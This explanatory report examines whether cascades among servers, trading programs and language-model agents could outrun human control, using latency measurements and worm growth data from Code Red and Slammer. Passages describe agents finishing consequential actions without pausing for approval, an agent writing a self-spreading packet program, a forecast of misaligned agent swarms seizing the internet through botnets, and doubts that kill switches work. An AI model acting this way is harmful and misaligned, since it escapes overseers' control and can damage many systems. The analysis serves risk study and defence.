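# How fast cascades among interacting machines could unfold, and whether people could stop them

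## What the question is and the terms it needs

Servers, trading programs and language-model agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools) act on one another over networks without waiting for people. A fault or an attack can pass from one machine to the next in milliseconds or seconds, and each machine may pass it on again. People need seconds to hours to notice, understand and stop such a cascade. The question of whether people can control something so much faster than themselves predates these networks. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a lecture printed in *Science*, that speed alone can put a machine beyond human control.

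Wiener wrote that people can in principle criticise and correct what a machine does, but their criticism may come long after it matters, and through that slowness "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". His example was a driver whose car has hit the wall by the time he reacts to what he sees. Part of the problem is that people steer by watching the results of what they have just done, so someone who cannot keep pace with the machine's data will not know when to turn it off, even with a hand on the switch. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but the patient falls over because he cannot sense his body's position. He concluded that where an action is also "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene before it is complete, people need to be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they want.

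Wiener had one machine and its operator in mind. Stretching the argument to many machines that act on one another takes further assumptions, and it helps to write them all out:

1. Machines can affect one another in seconds or less.
2. The effect grows as it passes on.
3. People cannot detect, understand and stop it before it has spread.
4. No automatic limit stops it first.
5. Nobody can undo the harm afterwards.

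Therefore people must build safety in before the cascade starts.

The premises about the gap between human and machine speed and about irrevocable harm come from Wiener, but those about growth from machine to machine and the lack of an automatic limit do not. The argument needs all five premises to hold of the same system at the same time, because people can outpace an effect that travels slowly, live with one that stays small and repair one that does no permanent damage. The premise about automatic limits is odd because a working limit is often one that somebody installed in advance. A system saved by such a limit contradicts the premise but supports the conclusion. The conclusion also goes further than Wiener's. He asked for the right purpose in the machine, but in a cascade every machine may be doing what its owner wanted, with the harm coming from how the machines are connected.

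### The terms

Testing the premises means putting numbers on them, which requires seven terms. An invented example illustrates nearly all of them. An office program reads incoming mail and automatically forwards some of it. One faulty message causes every copy of the program that reads it to forward it again.

- A *cascade* is a chain of effects in which each affected machine affects further machines, or strengthens the cause that affected it. The faulty message travels from one copy of the program to the next with no person sending it.
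- *Latency* is the time a signal takes to travel one way between two machines. The message leaves one office and reaches the next 40 milliseconds later.
- *Round-trip time* is the time for a signal to reach another machine and for the reply to return. The sending machine receives its confirmation of delivery after 80 milliseconds.
- *Step time* runs from a signal leaving one machine to the resulting signal leaving the next, and it includes travel, waiting and processing. The message travels for 40 milliseconds, waits one second in a queue and takes the program two seconds to read and forward, which makes 3.04 seconds.
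- The *reproduction number* is the average number of further machines that each affected machine affects. Each copy forwards the message to ten addresses, of which on average three run the program and have not yet had the message, so the number is three.
- *Loop gain* is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks on one pass around a feedback loop. Two shops' pricing programs each answer a rival's price cut with a cut 10% larger, so a cut of £1 by the first shop draws £1.10 from the second and then £1.21 from the first, a loop gain of 1.21.
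- *Human response time* runs from the start of a cascade to the moment a human command takes effect on it. The first message goes out at 9:00, an administrator notices at 9:05, and the block on forwarding takes effect at 9:20, which makes twenty minutes.

With a reproduction number of three, the thirteenth step alone reaches about 1.6 million machines, if there are that many to reach. Thirteen steps of 3.04 seconds take about forty seconds, while the administrator needed twenty minutes to act. Latency hardly matters in this case because it adds only 40 milliseconds to each step, but waiting can add much more. If each copy of the program checked its mail only every ten minutes, the same thirteen steps could take around two hours, and the administrator would have acted after the second or third.

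The definition of a cascade has two halves because effects can build up in two ways. They can spread to new machines, as the Slammer worm did in 2003 when it copied itself from server to server, and the reproduction number measures this spread. They can also circulate among the same machines, as sales did among trading programs in the flash crash of 2010, and loop gain measures how much they grow or shrink on each pass. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, and notes that such a cycle can dampen behaviour as well as amplify it. With either measure, an effect grows if the value is above one and dies away if it is below one.

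### What a cascade is easily confused with

One machine can do a great deal of harm quickly with no cascade at all. In the incidents that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines, the window for intervention closed before anyone could use it, sometimes because an agent finished a consequential action faster than anyone could reasonably react, sometimes because it never paused for approval. Wiener's car belongs here too. Speed defeats the human in these cases, but the effect goes no further unless other machines act on the result. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) has a formula for such single-agent risk, adapted from the way lenders estimate their losses on loans:

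expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius

The blast radius replaces the lender's exposure, which is the amount at stake when a borrower defaults. The product has no term for spread from one machine to the next, so the monograph needs a separate model in which contagion runs through the dependencies between agents.

Many machines can also fail together from a shared cause. A power cut takes down every server in a building, but no server brings down another, so the reproduction number is zero. One way to tell this from a cascade is to ask what would have happened if one of the early machines had been switched off beforehand. In a cascade, that might have saved the machines downstream of it, but it would have saved no others if the cause was shared. The difference determines which remedy works. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that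 the layout of a fleet of agents determines whether contagion takes off, but that only prevention or removing the common exposure can change the baseline of systemic risk.

A shared cause can set off a cascade. Hammond and colleagues point out that trading agents with similar strategies may all sell at once because they read the same signal, and that the problem could grow much worse if a few AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly diverse agents. The shared signal causes the initial selling, and a cascade begins if the resulting fall in price prompts more selling.

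Failures that happen close together are weak evidence of a cascade unless someone shows that one led to another, and sometimes they don't share a cause either. After outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a technology contact's belief that superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* gives more ordinary explanations: a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. Mullin also described the incidents as individually unrelated.

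In slow drift, the opposite case, people have plenty of time to act but do not notice the problem. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) separates sudden catastrophes, such as a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid that blacks out a country, from slow, large-scale erosion, such as the polarisation that grows out of social media and its ranking algorithms. One of Wiener's examples is closer to slow drift than to a fast cascade. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A faster off switch would not have helped him, because he lacked the information that would have led him to use it.

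### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term *tight coupling* to the study of accidents to describe the condition in which one failure leads to another. It means there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (*Normal Accidents*, quoted in *when accidents are normal*), so what happens in one directly affects the other. Perrow's theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, operators of a tightly coupled system cannot delay a process or change the order of its steps, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.

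Perrow distinguished coupling from complexity. He used "complexity" to mean the chance that small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, so engineers can understand which part has failed and still be unable to keep the failure from spreading to other parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision. Understanding a failure is therefore separate from having time to act on it, and the premise about human response requires both.

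It is also hard to decide who should stop a cascade in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Fast, invariable processes require decisions from the top, because only people there can see the whole system. But when parts of the system interact unexpectedly, the nearest operators need to decide, because only they can make sense of what is happening. Perrow saw no clear way to have both without massive redesign and the resulting inefficiency.

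Perrow's comparison of tight and loose coupling also reaches the conclusion of the argument from speed. When something breaks in a loosely coupled system, people can find buffers and substitutes by luck, but in a tightly coupled system they have only the ones designers deliberately built in. Designers can also loosen a system. In Perrow's example of air traffic control, separation rules and narrow routes removed some of the coupling between aircraft.

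Tight coupling does not by itself make events too fast for people to intervene, though. At Three Mile Island, over half the core melted. According to *Accidents, Normal*, all of it could have melted if someone who had just arrived had not seen what was wrong about two hours into the accident. *Book Review*, a review of Perrow's book, describes tightly coupled parts as having prompt and major impacts on each other, and it measures slowness by how long people take to think.

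### Who raises the concern about AI agents

Since 2025 the worry has come mostly from researchers on multi-agent systems and from financial regulators. Hammond and colleagues, in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argue that competition forces firms to run trading agents much faster than their human overseers, and they expect more instability wherever fast-moving agents become common. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) extends this to bargaining, suggesting that agents might come to negotiate at high frequency and that a crash in their markets could spread to the real economy if little separates the two. *Looking Forward* (2025), on the reliability of AI agents, uses power grids as its model, since researchers have studied cascading failures there extensively, and warns that one agent's errors can spread to every agent that depends on it.

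The Bank of England is treating the matter as a question of financial stability. In April 2026 it said it was running scenario analyses and simulations, focused on herding that could amplify sell-offs (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In June its deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a European Central Bank forum that AI agents were transforming cyber risk, markets and payments (Breeden, *Agents of change*, 2026). She also said there that having a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026).

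*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) suggests that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against agents, and that close oversight costs money and removes much of the reason for having an autonomous agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) are most concerned with agents that belong to different organisations, where a failure can arise between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) assumes that machines will have to make the first intervention. It proposes circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically halt or slow the agents when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, so that the anomaly can be analysed afterwards.

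The boldest forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK, he wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Link-by-link accounts of a cascade are found only in fiction. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a November 2025 article, describes a "Great Agentic Cascade" set in July 2028. A bug takes down a large internet provider, and its customers' agents rent servers at other cloud firms. The agents there mistake the rush for a cyberattack and shut customers out. Companies fall back on their own machines, and the jump in electricity demand leads the power utilities' agents to impose blackouts. The story takes place over days but gives no duration for any single link.

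## How long one machine takes to affect another

The first premise of the argument from speed is that machines can affect one another in seconds or less. Whether they can depends on the step time. Its processing part divides into working out a response (computation) and carrying it out (action):

step time = travel + waiting + computation + action

Any one of the four delays can be much longer than the others. Waiting is the longest, for example, when the mail-forwarding program checks for messages only every ten minutes. If a machine responds by copying a one-gigabyte file over a line that carries one gigabit a second, the copying takes eight seconds, however short the cable is. But travel time has a minimum that no engineer can remove, which limits how fast a cascade could cross a given distance.

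### The speed-of-light floor

Light covers 299,792 km a second in a vacuum, and no signal goes faster. Long-distance internet traffic mostly runs through glass fibre, which slows light by about a third. Brodsky's *It's Time To Learn About Latency* (2025) gives the speed in fibre as roughly 203,000 km a second, and *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026) gives it as 204,000. At a rounded 200,000 km a second, every 100 km of cable adds half a millisecond each way, or one millisecond to a round trip. The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 km away along the surface, so a signal through fibre needs at least about 100 milliseconds to get there, and 200 to get there and back.

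This limit can be used to detect false claims about where a machine is. In *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, Ye, Ryan and colleagues (2026) set up 42 servers in 29 countries and waited for connection attempts from the automated scanners that constantly probe machines across the internet. The servers answered each attempt and timed the scanner's reply. A scanner that replies within one millisecond can be at most 100 km away, while one that replies within 100 milliseconds could be anywhere within 10,000 km, an area covering about half of the Earth's surface. Of the 113,655 addresses tested this way, 6% were listed in at least one of two commercial databases at a location too far away for the reply to have arrived so quickly.

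Radio waves in air and laser beams between satellites travel at nearly the full speed of light, faster than signals in fibre. *cISP* (2018) proposed an internet provider built on microwave links between towers for this reason. At full light speed, a straight path to the far side of the Earth would take 67 milliseconds one way, compared with 100 in fibre. Both figures are far below a second, so distance on Earth cannot by itself make the first premise false.

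### Measured round trips

Microsoft publishes median round-trip times between regions of Azure, its cloud service. The table below compares four of them, for the thirty days ending 29 June 2025, with the fibre floor for the approximate shortest distance over the Earth's surface.

| Route | Distance | Floor, round trip | Measured, round trip | Measured ÷ floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London to Cardiff | 210 km | 2 ms | 7 ms | 3.3 |
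| Virginia to London | 5,900 km | 59 ms | 79 ms | 1.3 |
| Virginia to Sydney | 15,700 km | 157 ms | 201 ms | 1.3 |
| Johannesburg to Sydney | 11,000 km | 110 ms | 382 ms | 3.5 |

The busy long routes come within a third of the physical limit. Johannesburg to Sydney is the exception. It is much shorter than Virginia to Sydney but takes almost twice as long. The traffic probably goes up through Europe and back down, judging by Microsoft's other figures. The round trip from Johannesburg to the south of France takes 153 milliseconds and the one from the south of France to Sydney takes 230, for a total of 383.

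On routes that cross an ocean, signals spend most of their time in undersea cables. In *Monitoring Latency on Submarine Cables*, Weaver, Veitch and colleagues estimated the minimum round trip over 101 undersea links, using a month of data from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices hosted by volunteers. Their estimates ranged from about 5 milliseconds between the Netherlands and England to 170 milliseconds between the Philippines and California. For three transatlantic cables, they checked their estimates against instruments on the routers at either end, which gave minimums of 63 to 70 milliseconds. If Microsoft's traffic uses similar cables, the land portions and the equipment add only 10 or 15 milliseconds to the trip between Virginia and London.

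Latencies are similar on other cloud networks. *Geographical Centralization Resilience in Ethereum's Block-Building Paradigms* (2025) averages the median latencies between Google's data centres on different continents. The average is lowest for North America, at 143 milliseconds, and highest for South America, at 210 milliseconds.

Satellite links used to have much longer delays than other connections. The older services use satellites about 22,000 miles up, and a round trip covers that height four times, which takes about 470 milliseconds even at the speed of light. According to the consumer technology site Techlicious, two such services, HughesNet and Viasat, were still above 670 milliseconds in early 2026. Starlink's satellites orbit at around 340 miles. Starlink reports a median of 25.7 milliseconds for its US customers at peak hours in June 2025, while Techlicious puts its national median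 at around 50. The figures may differ because Starlink times the trip from the customer's router to the internet, and a test server can be farther away. Delays are longer in remote places. *Deciphering Region-Level Signatures from Latency Measurements in LEO Satellite Internet* (2026) found minimum round trips of 15 to 18 milliseconds in Seattle and Victoria but 35 to 40 in Ulukhaktok, in the Canadian Arctic, whose traffic joins the ground network in distant Seattle.

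Delays are much shorter for a machine close to a data centre. When the network company Cloudflare opened a site in Wroclaw, the average round trip for its free users there fell from 19 milliseconds to 12, according to Cloudflare's *Agents Week* (2026).

### Why real paths are slower than the floor

Singla, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Speed of Light Internet*, reported that internet delays are typically more than ten times, and often more than a hundred times, the minimum set by the speed of light. These ratios are higher than Microsoft's figures suggest because Singla and colleagues timed more than a single signal. A follow-up study by Bozkurt, Aguirre and colleagues (2017), *Why Is the Internet so Slow?!*, measured the parts of the delay separately. From 102 locations, mostly at universities, the researchers fetched the front pages of popular websites in 138 countries,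 without the images. The median fetch took 36.5 times as long as light would need for the round trip in a vacuum. A ping, which is one small message and its echo, took only 3.1 times as long.

In a cascade, an effect that fits into one message takes about as long as a ping to reach the next machine, while one that requires the machines to exchange several messages takes many times longer.

Light travels 1.5 times slower in fibre than in a vacuum. This explains part of the ping's factor of 3.1 and leaves a factor of about two for everything else. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) reports nearly the same factor in a rule of thumb suggested by earlier measurements, in which latency is 2.1 times the straight-line distance divided by the speed of light in fibre.

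Extra distance accounts for much of the remaining factor of two. Brodsky points out that land cables follow railways, highways and pipelines, while undersea cables go around fishing grounds, anchorages and earthquake zones. *cISP* notes that commercial arrangements between internet providers add further detours, because two providers might not connect to each other anywhere along the shortest fibre. Bozkurt and colleagues give the example of traffic from the eastern United States to Portugal, which had to land in northern Europe and then go south. They also saw traffic between neighbouring places take long routes around the globe.

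The equipment along the route also adds delay. Each router has to read a message and put it on the next line, and in heavy traffic the message may first wait in the router's buffer, as a primer from the technical publisher O'Reilly explains. *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026), a paper on where to place the computers that run AI models, makes a rough estimate for routes without measurements. It divides the distance by 200 km per millisecond and adds a flat 20 milliseconds for routing, switching and protocols. A signal travels 4,000 km through fibre in 20 milliseconds, so on this estimate the overhead exceeds the travel time for any two machines less than 4,000 km apart. The flat allowance is a stopgap for missing data and is far too high for some short routes, such as London to Cardiff, where the round trip takes 7 milliseconds in all.

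Queues inside the network were short. In a run of thirty pings from the university machines, the second-slowest was typically about 1% slower than the fastest. Home users saw larger swings, of up to 9 milliseconds within a two-hour window in the central United States and around 25 in Britain. These measurements are from ordinary days, though, and a cascade that sends a lot of traffic could fill the buffers along its path. Waiting would then take up more of each step than in any of these measurements.

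Delays are also longer at the edges of the network than in the middle. Bozkurt and colleagues measured pings between RIPE Atlas devices, which mostly sit in homes and offices, and found that the median round trip took 7 to 12 times as long as light would need in a vacuum. Large cloud networks have become faster. Ye and colleagues cite an older finding that only 0.04% of measured paths beat four-ninths of the speed of light, but Microsoft's signals between Virginia and London now average about half the speed of light, even without allowing for bends in the cable. A cascade's signals would therefore take several times longer to cover the same distance between home computers than between servers in data centres.

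### What opening a connection costs

Two machines that have not been in contact usually have to set up a connection before one can affect the other. Under TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, the first machine sends a connection request and waits for the reply before it sends any data, which takes one round trip. If the connection is encrypted, the machines then set up encryption keys in a second exchange, the TLS handshake. Bozkurt and colleagues found that this handshake was the largest single delay in fetching an encrypted page, at roughly three round trips. The version of TLS published in 2018 normally takes one.

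A round trip between Virginia and London takes 79 milliseconds. If both directions take equally long, a single message sent with no set-up arrives in about 40 milliseconds. If the program must first open a TCP connection, the data arrives after one and a half round trips, or 119 milliseconds. Adding the newer encryption raises this to two and a half round trips, or 198 milliseconds. With the three-round-trip handshake of 2016 instead, the data would take 356 milliseconds, nine times as long as the message sent with no set-up.

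The first machine may also need to look up the other's address through the domain name system (DNS). The time this takes depends on whether a nearby server already has the answer. *Public DNS Resolvers Meet Content Delivery Networks* (2025) measured lookups that 32 devices in Africa made through Google's DNS service. For sites hosted by Cloudflare, the median lookup took about 15 milliseconds when the service had the answer stored and about 165 milliseconds when it had to fetch it.

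The server then sends the data over TCP, which starts slowly and speeds up as confirmations come back, so even a small page takes several round trips. In total, the median unencrypted page fetch in Bozkurt and colleagues' data took 10.7 times as long as a ping to the same server.

Machines that communicate often can avoid nearly all of this set-up time by keeping a connection open and storing each other's addresses. A cascade along links already in daily use, such as those between a company's own servers or between a bank and its payment provider, starts with the short 40-millisecond step. A cascade that has to find new machines must repeat the set-up at every link, unless what it sends fits into a single message that needs no connection.

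### How long the machine itself takes

For the simplest machines, computation adds almost no delay. A modern processor runs through about three billion cycles a second. A program that receives a message, picks the next address from a list and forwards the message might use thirty thousand cycles, which takes ten microseconds (millionths of a second). Even if that estimate is a hundred times too low, the computation would take only one fortieth of the time a signal needs to cross the Atlantic. Putting a 400-byte message onto a gigabit line takes about three microseconds more.

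Ye and colleagues' data support this. They compared the time a scanner took to complete a connection with the time the same address took to answer a ping or another simple probe. The median difference was 2.8 milliseconds, and for three-quarters of the pairs it was 10 milliseconds or less. Software that answers automatically therefore adds very little to the travel time, which makes up nearly the whole step for a program that only forwards or reacts to packets.

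An ordinary web service does more work per request, such as searching a database. In Bozkurt and colleagues' measurements, the median time from sending a request to receiving the first byte of the answer was about two round trips. Travel takes up one round trip, so the server's work took about as long as a second one, or roughly 150 milliseconds at the distances in their data. For about a quarter of the connections, the server needed less than 10 milliseconds. Computation and travel take comparable time in these services, and opening a new connection can take longer than either.

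When trading firms pay to put their computers in the same building as the exchange's, computation and waiting at the exchange take up most of the step, rather than distance. A signal crosses 100 metres of fibre in half a microsecond. Ten thousand processor cycles, or about three microseconds, are plenty for a program that only compares a price with a threshold and sends an order prepared in advance, though this is again an estimate from processor speed. The order then has to join the exchange's queue, and the exchange has to match it and publish the new price before another program can react, so the full step from one program to the next takes longer than either program's own part of it. Some exchanges also deliberately delay orders for a moment.

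When the reaction has to reach another city, travel time again makes up most of the delay. A signal covers the roughly 1,150 km between Chicago and New York in 5.8 milliseconds one way through perfectly straight fibre, or 3.8 milliseconds by microwave. Brodsky notes that a few milliseconds can change how profitable a trading operation is.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is slower by several orders of magnitude because it takes time to produce text. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has to process its whole input before it can produce the first token, and it then produces the rest one at a time because each token depends on the ones before it.

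ComputeSDK's *Cloudflare AI Gateway AI Gateway Benchmarks* reports timings from 24 July 2026 for one service that relays requests to language models. Looking up the address and opening the TCP connection took 0.9 milliseconds each, and the encryption handshake took 5.9. Over a connection that was already open, the first token took 624 milliseconds to arrive, and the rest of the text followed at 88 tokens a second. These are medians from a single vendor's test of one service, and other models on other hardware will be faster or slower. But set-up took less than 8 of the 657 milliseconds between the start of a fresh request and the first token, so the network would hardly matter even if the other figures were quite far off.

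Suppose an agent receives a message, writes 500 tokens and sends the result on. At roughly 100 tokens a second, writing takes about 5 seconds. Sending the result over the network, even to another continent, takes about 0.1 seconds, a fiftieth as long. If specialised chips raised the writing speed to 1,000 tokens a second, writing would take about 0.5 seconds, still five times as long as sending.

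The wait for the first token matters more as the model writes faster. With a 0.6-second wait, the whole step takes 5.7 seconds at the lower output speed and 1.2 seconds at the higher one, so writing ten times as fast makes the step less than five times as fast. If the text appeared instantly, the step would still take 0.7 seconds, most of it spent by the model reading its input. The wait also matters more when the output is short. At the speed ComputeSDK measured, an agent that responds with only a twenty-token command would finish in under a second, while one that first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning would need nearly two minutes.

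Most agents do more than write one reply. They call a tool, such as a web search or a database query, read what comes back and then decide on the next call. Each round adds another wait for the first token, more output and the tool's own running time:

agent's working time = number of rounds × (time to first token + tokens written ÷ output speed + tool time)

An agent that works in three rounds, writing 200 tokens and fetching a web page from across the Atlantic in each, would take about 11 seconds. At ComputeSDK's speeds, the model takes 0.62 seconds to produce the first token in each round and another 2.27 seconds to write the text. Fetching the page adds about 0.85 seconds, based on Bozkurt and colleagues' ratio of 10.7 pings per page and today's transatlantic round trip, which brings each round to 3.7 seconds. Writing takes the most time in this example, but that depends on the tool.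 If the tool runs a set of software tests that takes ten minutes, the tests take up nearly all the time and the model's speed makes little difference to the total.

### Are language models too slow for a fast cascade?

Cascades of messages from one language model to another cannot happen in milliseconds. Each model has to read before it can write, so each step takes more than half a second even under the most generous assumptions above. For these cascades, the comparison with computer worms or trading programs is misleading, which is one objection to the whole worry about AI agents.

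But an agent can also pass an effect on through an ordinary program, either by writing and starting one or by setting off one that already exists. Suppose it spends a minute writing a short program that sends a packet to every address on a list, and each machine that receives the packet then sends packets in the same way. The minute is spent only once, and each later step takes only as long as a packet program takes, about 40 milliseconds across the Atlantic. In one simulation, a worm of this type reached nearly all of its targets in about half a second. An agent that sells shares can trigger fast steps with even less effort, because the trading programs that react to its order are already running.

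The strength of this reply depends on how alike the machines are. A fixed program does only what its author foresaw, which is enough if every target has the same flaw. But if the targets have different defences, or if the way in is to persuade another agent with a message that fits its task, a person or machine has to work out the next move at each link, which again adds seconds. The objection therefore holds for cascades that need fresh judgement at every step but fails for uniform machines, and a great many machines run the same software.

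The objection is also weaker than it seems, because an agent can be thousands of times slower than a packet program and still be too fast for the administrator in the earlier example. He needed twenty minutes to block the faulty message. With the same reproduction number of three, thirteen steps of 11 seconds each would take less than two and a half minutes.

The first premise therefore holds easily for packet programs, trading programs and most web services. It also holds for language-model agents that give one fairly short reply, but it fails as stated for agents that reason at length or run slow tools, because they take minutes. The table lists the step times. The processing times for packet and trading programs are estimated from processor speed, and the agent's speeds are the assumed or measured ones from the examples above.

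| Kind of machine | Travel and connection set-up | Computation and action | Step time | Largest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program beside the exchange | about 0.001 ms | about 0.003 ms, plus the exchange's own processing | upwards of 0.004 ms | Computation and the exchange's queue |
| Trading program reacting to an exchange 1,150 km away | 4–6 ms | as above | 4–6 ms, plus the exchange's own processing | Travel |
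| Packet program, across the Atlantic | 40 ms | about 0.01 ms | 40 ms | Travel |
| Packet program, far side of the Earth | 100–200 ms | about 0.01 ms | 100–200 ms | Travel |
| Web service, new encrypted connection across the Atlantic | 200–360 ms | 10–150 ms | 0.2–0.5 s | Connection set-up |
| Language-model agent, 500 tokens at 1,000 a second | 0.1 s | 1.1 s | 1.2 s | Wait for the first token, then writing |
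| Language-model agent, 500 tokens at 100 a second | 0.1 s | 5.6 s | 5.7 s | Writing |
| Language-model agent, three rounds with web pages | 0.1 s | 11 s | 11 s | Writing |
| Any program that checks for messages every ten minutes | under 1 s | varies | 5 minutes on average, plus computation | Waiting |

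## How fast an effect multiplies from machine to machine

How soon a cascade becomes large depends on how long each step takes and how many further machines each affected machine reaches. The second premise of the argument from speed is that the effect grows as it passes from machine to machine. The best measurements of such growth come from computer worms, programs that copy themselves across a network.

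### Two models of growth

In a branching tree, the first machine affects R others, each of those affects R more, and so on, where R is the reproduction number. If R is above one, reaching N machines takes about

steps = log N ÷ log R

A cascade reaches a million machines in 20 steps if each machine affects two others, six if it affects ten and two if it affects a thousand. The size of the network matters little, since with R at ten, a billion machines take only three more steps than a million. Multiplying the number of steps by the step time gives the duration, so six steps take about a quarter of a second for a packet program working across the Atlantic and just over a minute for the language-model agent that needs 11 seconds. A larger R does not always speed up the cascade, because a machine that contacts a thousand others has to send a thousand messages, which lengthens its step.

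The tree never runs out of machines, but real networks do. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, therefore described worms with the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in a limited population:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of the vulnerable machines that already carry the worm, and K is the number of machines that each infected machine infects per hour at the start. As a rises, more and more attempts land on machines that already have the worm, and only the remaining 1 − a succeed. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

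a = e^(K(t − T)) ÷ (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

T is the moment when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Well before T, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69 ÷ K hours (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). After T, growth slows until nearly all of the vulnerable machines are infected.

The model assumes that the number of vulnerable machines is fixed, that K is the same for every machine, that worms pick their targets at random, and that an infected machine stays infected. Under the last assumption, R has no fixed value, because each machine keeps infecting others for as long as it runs. R is K multiplied by the time a machine stays active, so the worm would die out if people removed each infected machine within 1 ÷ K hours on average.

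### Code Red

In July 2001 the Code Red worm attacked web servers through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June. The worm was designed to try internet addresses at random, but its first version had a mistake in the random number generator, so every infected machine tried the same addresses in the same order. New infections therefore added almost no new targets, and this version spread linearly and never got far.

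A corrected version appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. It was otherwise almost the same program and used the same flaw. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in less than fourteen hours, with new infections peaking at over 2,000 a minute. Machines infected in the first outbreak were as busy as those in the second, but an effect multiplies only if newly affected machines reach machines that the others have not already reached.

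Staniford and his co-authors fitted the logistic curve to the probes (attempted infections) arriving at one site and found a K of 1.8 an hour, which means a doubling every 23 minutes. At that rate, a worm that starts on a single machine takes about 7.1 hours to reach half of 360,000 machines. If it started at 10:00, it would reach the halfway point shortly after 17:00, close to the fitted curve's 16:54. The agreement is partly luck, since nobody knows how many machines carried the new version at the start.

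An observer would have seen little activity for most of those seven hours. The worm takes about five hours to reach its first 10,000 machines and only two more to reach 180,000. Growth had nearly stopped by midnight UTC, when the worm stopped spreading as programmed.

Code Red began spreading again on 1 August, but this time K was only 0.7, which means the number of infected machines doubled every hour. The program had not changed, but administrators had spent eleven days patching their servers, so a random probe hit a vulnerable one less often. Staniford and colleagues inferred that slightly more than half of the machines had been fixed. Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of that day. This was a smaller drop than the change in K suggests, but they also attributed it to patching.

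### Slammer

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and spread through Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. They report that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds early on, compared with about every 37 minutes for the Code Red worm.

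Both of these doubling times are probably too long. Moore and colleagues derived the 8.5 seconds from an infection rate of seven machines a minute, but 8.5 seconds is roughly 1 ÷ K for that rate, the time in which the number of infected machines grows 2.7-fold. The number doubles in 5.9 seconds. In a later paper, several of the same researchers call the 8.5 seconds a "time constant", the correct name for 1 ÷ K. Code Red's 37 minutes likewise matches 1 ÷ K for a rate of 1.6 an hour, close to the fitted 1.8. The error doesn't affect the comparison between the worms because it applies equally to both.

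Slammer spread faster than Code Red because it didn't have to wait for replies. Code Red had to open a TCP connection to each address it tried, and most addresses never answered. Each infected server ran 99 attempts at once but got through only about 11 a second, so an attempt took nine seconds on average. Slammer fitted into one 404-byte packet and needed no connection, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its network link allowed. That was about 4,000 a second on average, and 26,000 in the fastest case Moore and colleagues observed.

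For a worm that searches at random, K follows from the number of probes and the chance that one of them hits:

K = probes sent per machine × vulnerable machines ÷ number of addresses

The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses at the time. The table compares the rates from this formula with the measured rates, using the number of known infections as a stand-in for the number of vulnerable machines.

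| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Probes per second from each machine | 11 | 4,000 |
| Known infections | 359,000 | 75,000 |
| Probes needed for one hit | 12,000 | 57,000 |
| K, calculated | 3.3 an hour | 4.2 a minute |
| K, fitted to the data | 1.8 an hour | 7 a minute |

The formula is right to within a factor of two for both worms. Its result for Slammer is too low, possibly because more than 75,000 machines were vulnerable. Moore and colleagues say the true number of infections may have been considerably higher. Slammer had about a fifth as many targets as Code Red but spread more than a hundred times as fast, because each infected machine sent about 360 times as many probes.

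Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings. That is 2.3 minutes at 8.5 seconds per doubling, or 1.6 minutes at 5.9 seconds. Slammer took longer because it ran out of bandwidth. In just under three minutes it reached 55 million probes a second across the internet, the number that 14,000 machines would send at the early average rate. After that, newly infected machines mostly had to share lines that were already full, so they added little to the total, and some networks shut down under the load. The probe counts follow the logistic curve closely up to that point and then abruptly level off.

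It is less certain how long the rest took. At 55 million probes a second, random probing would cover 90% of all addresses in about three minutes, but Moore and colleagues estimate that the rest took a little more than ten. Their most accurate monitor failed temporarily 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak. They believe the worm infected most of its victims in the first few minutes, which would make ten minutes an upper limit.

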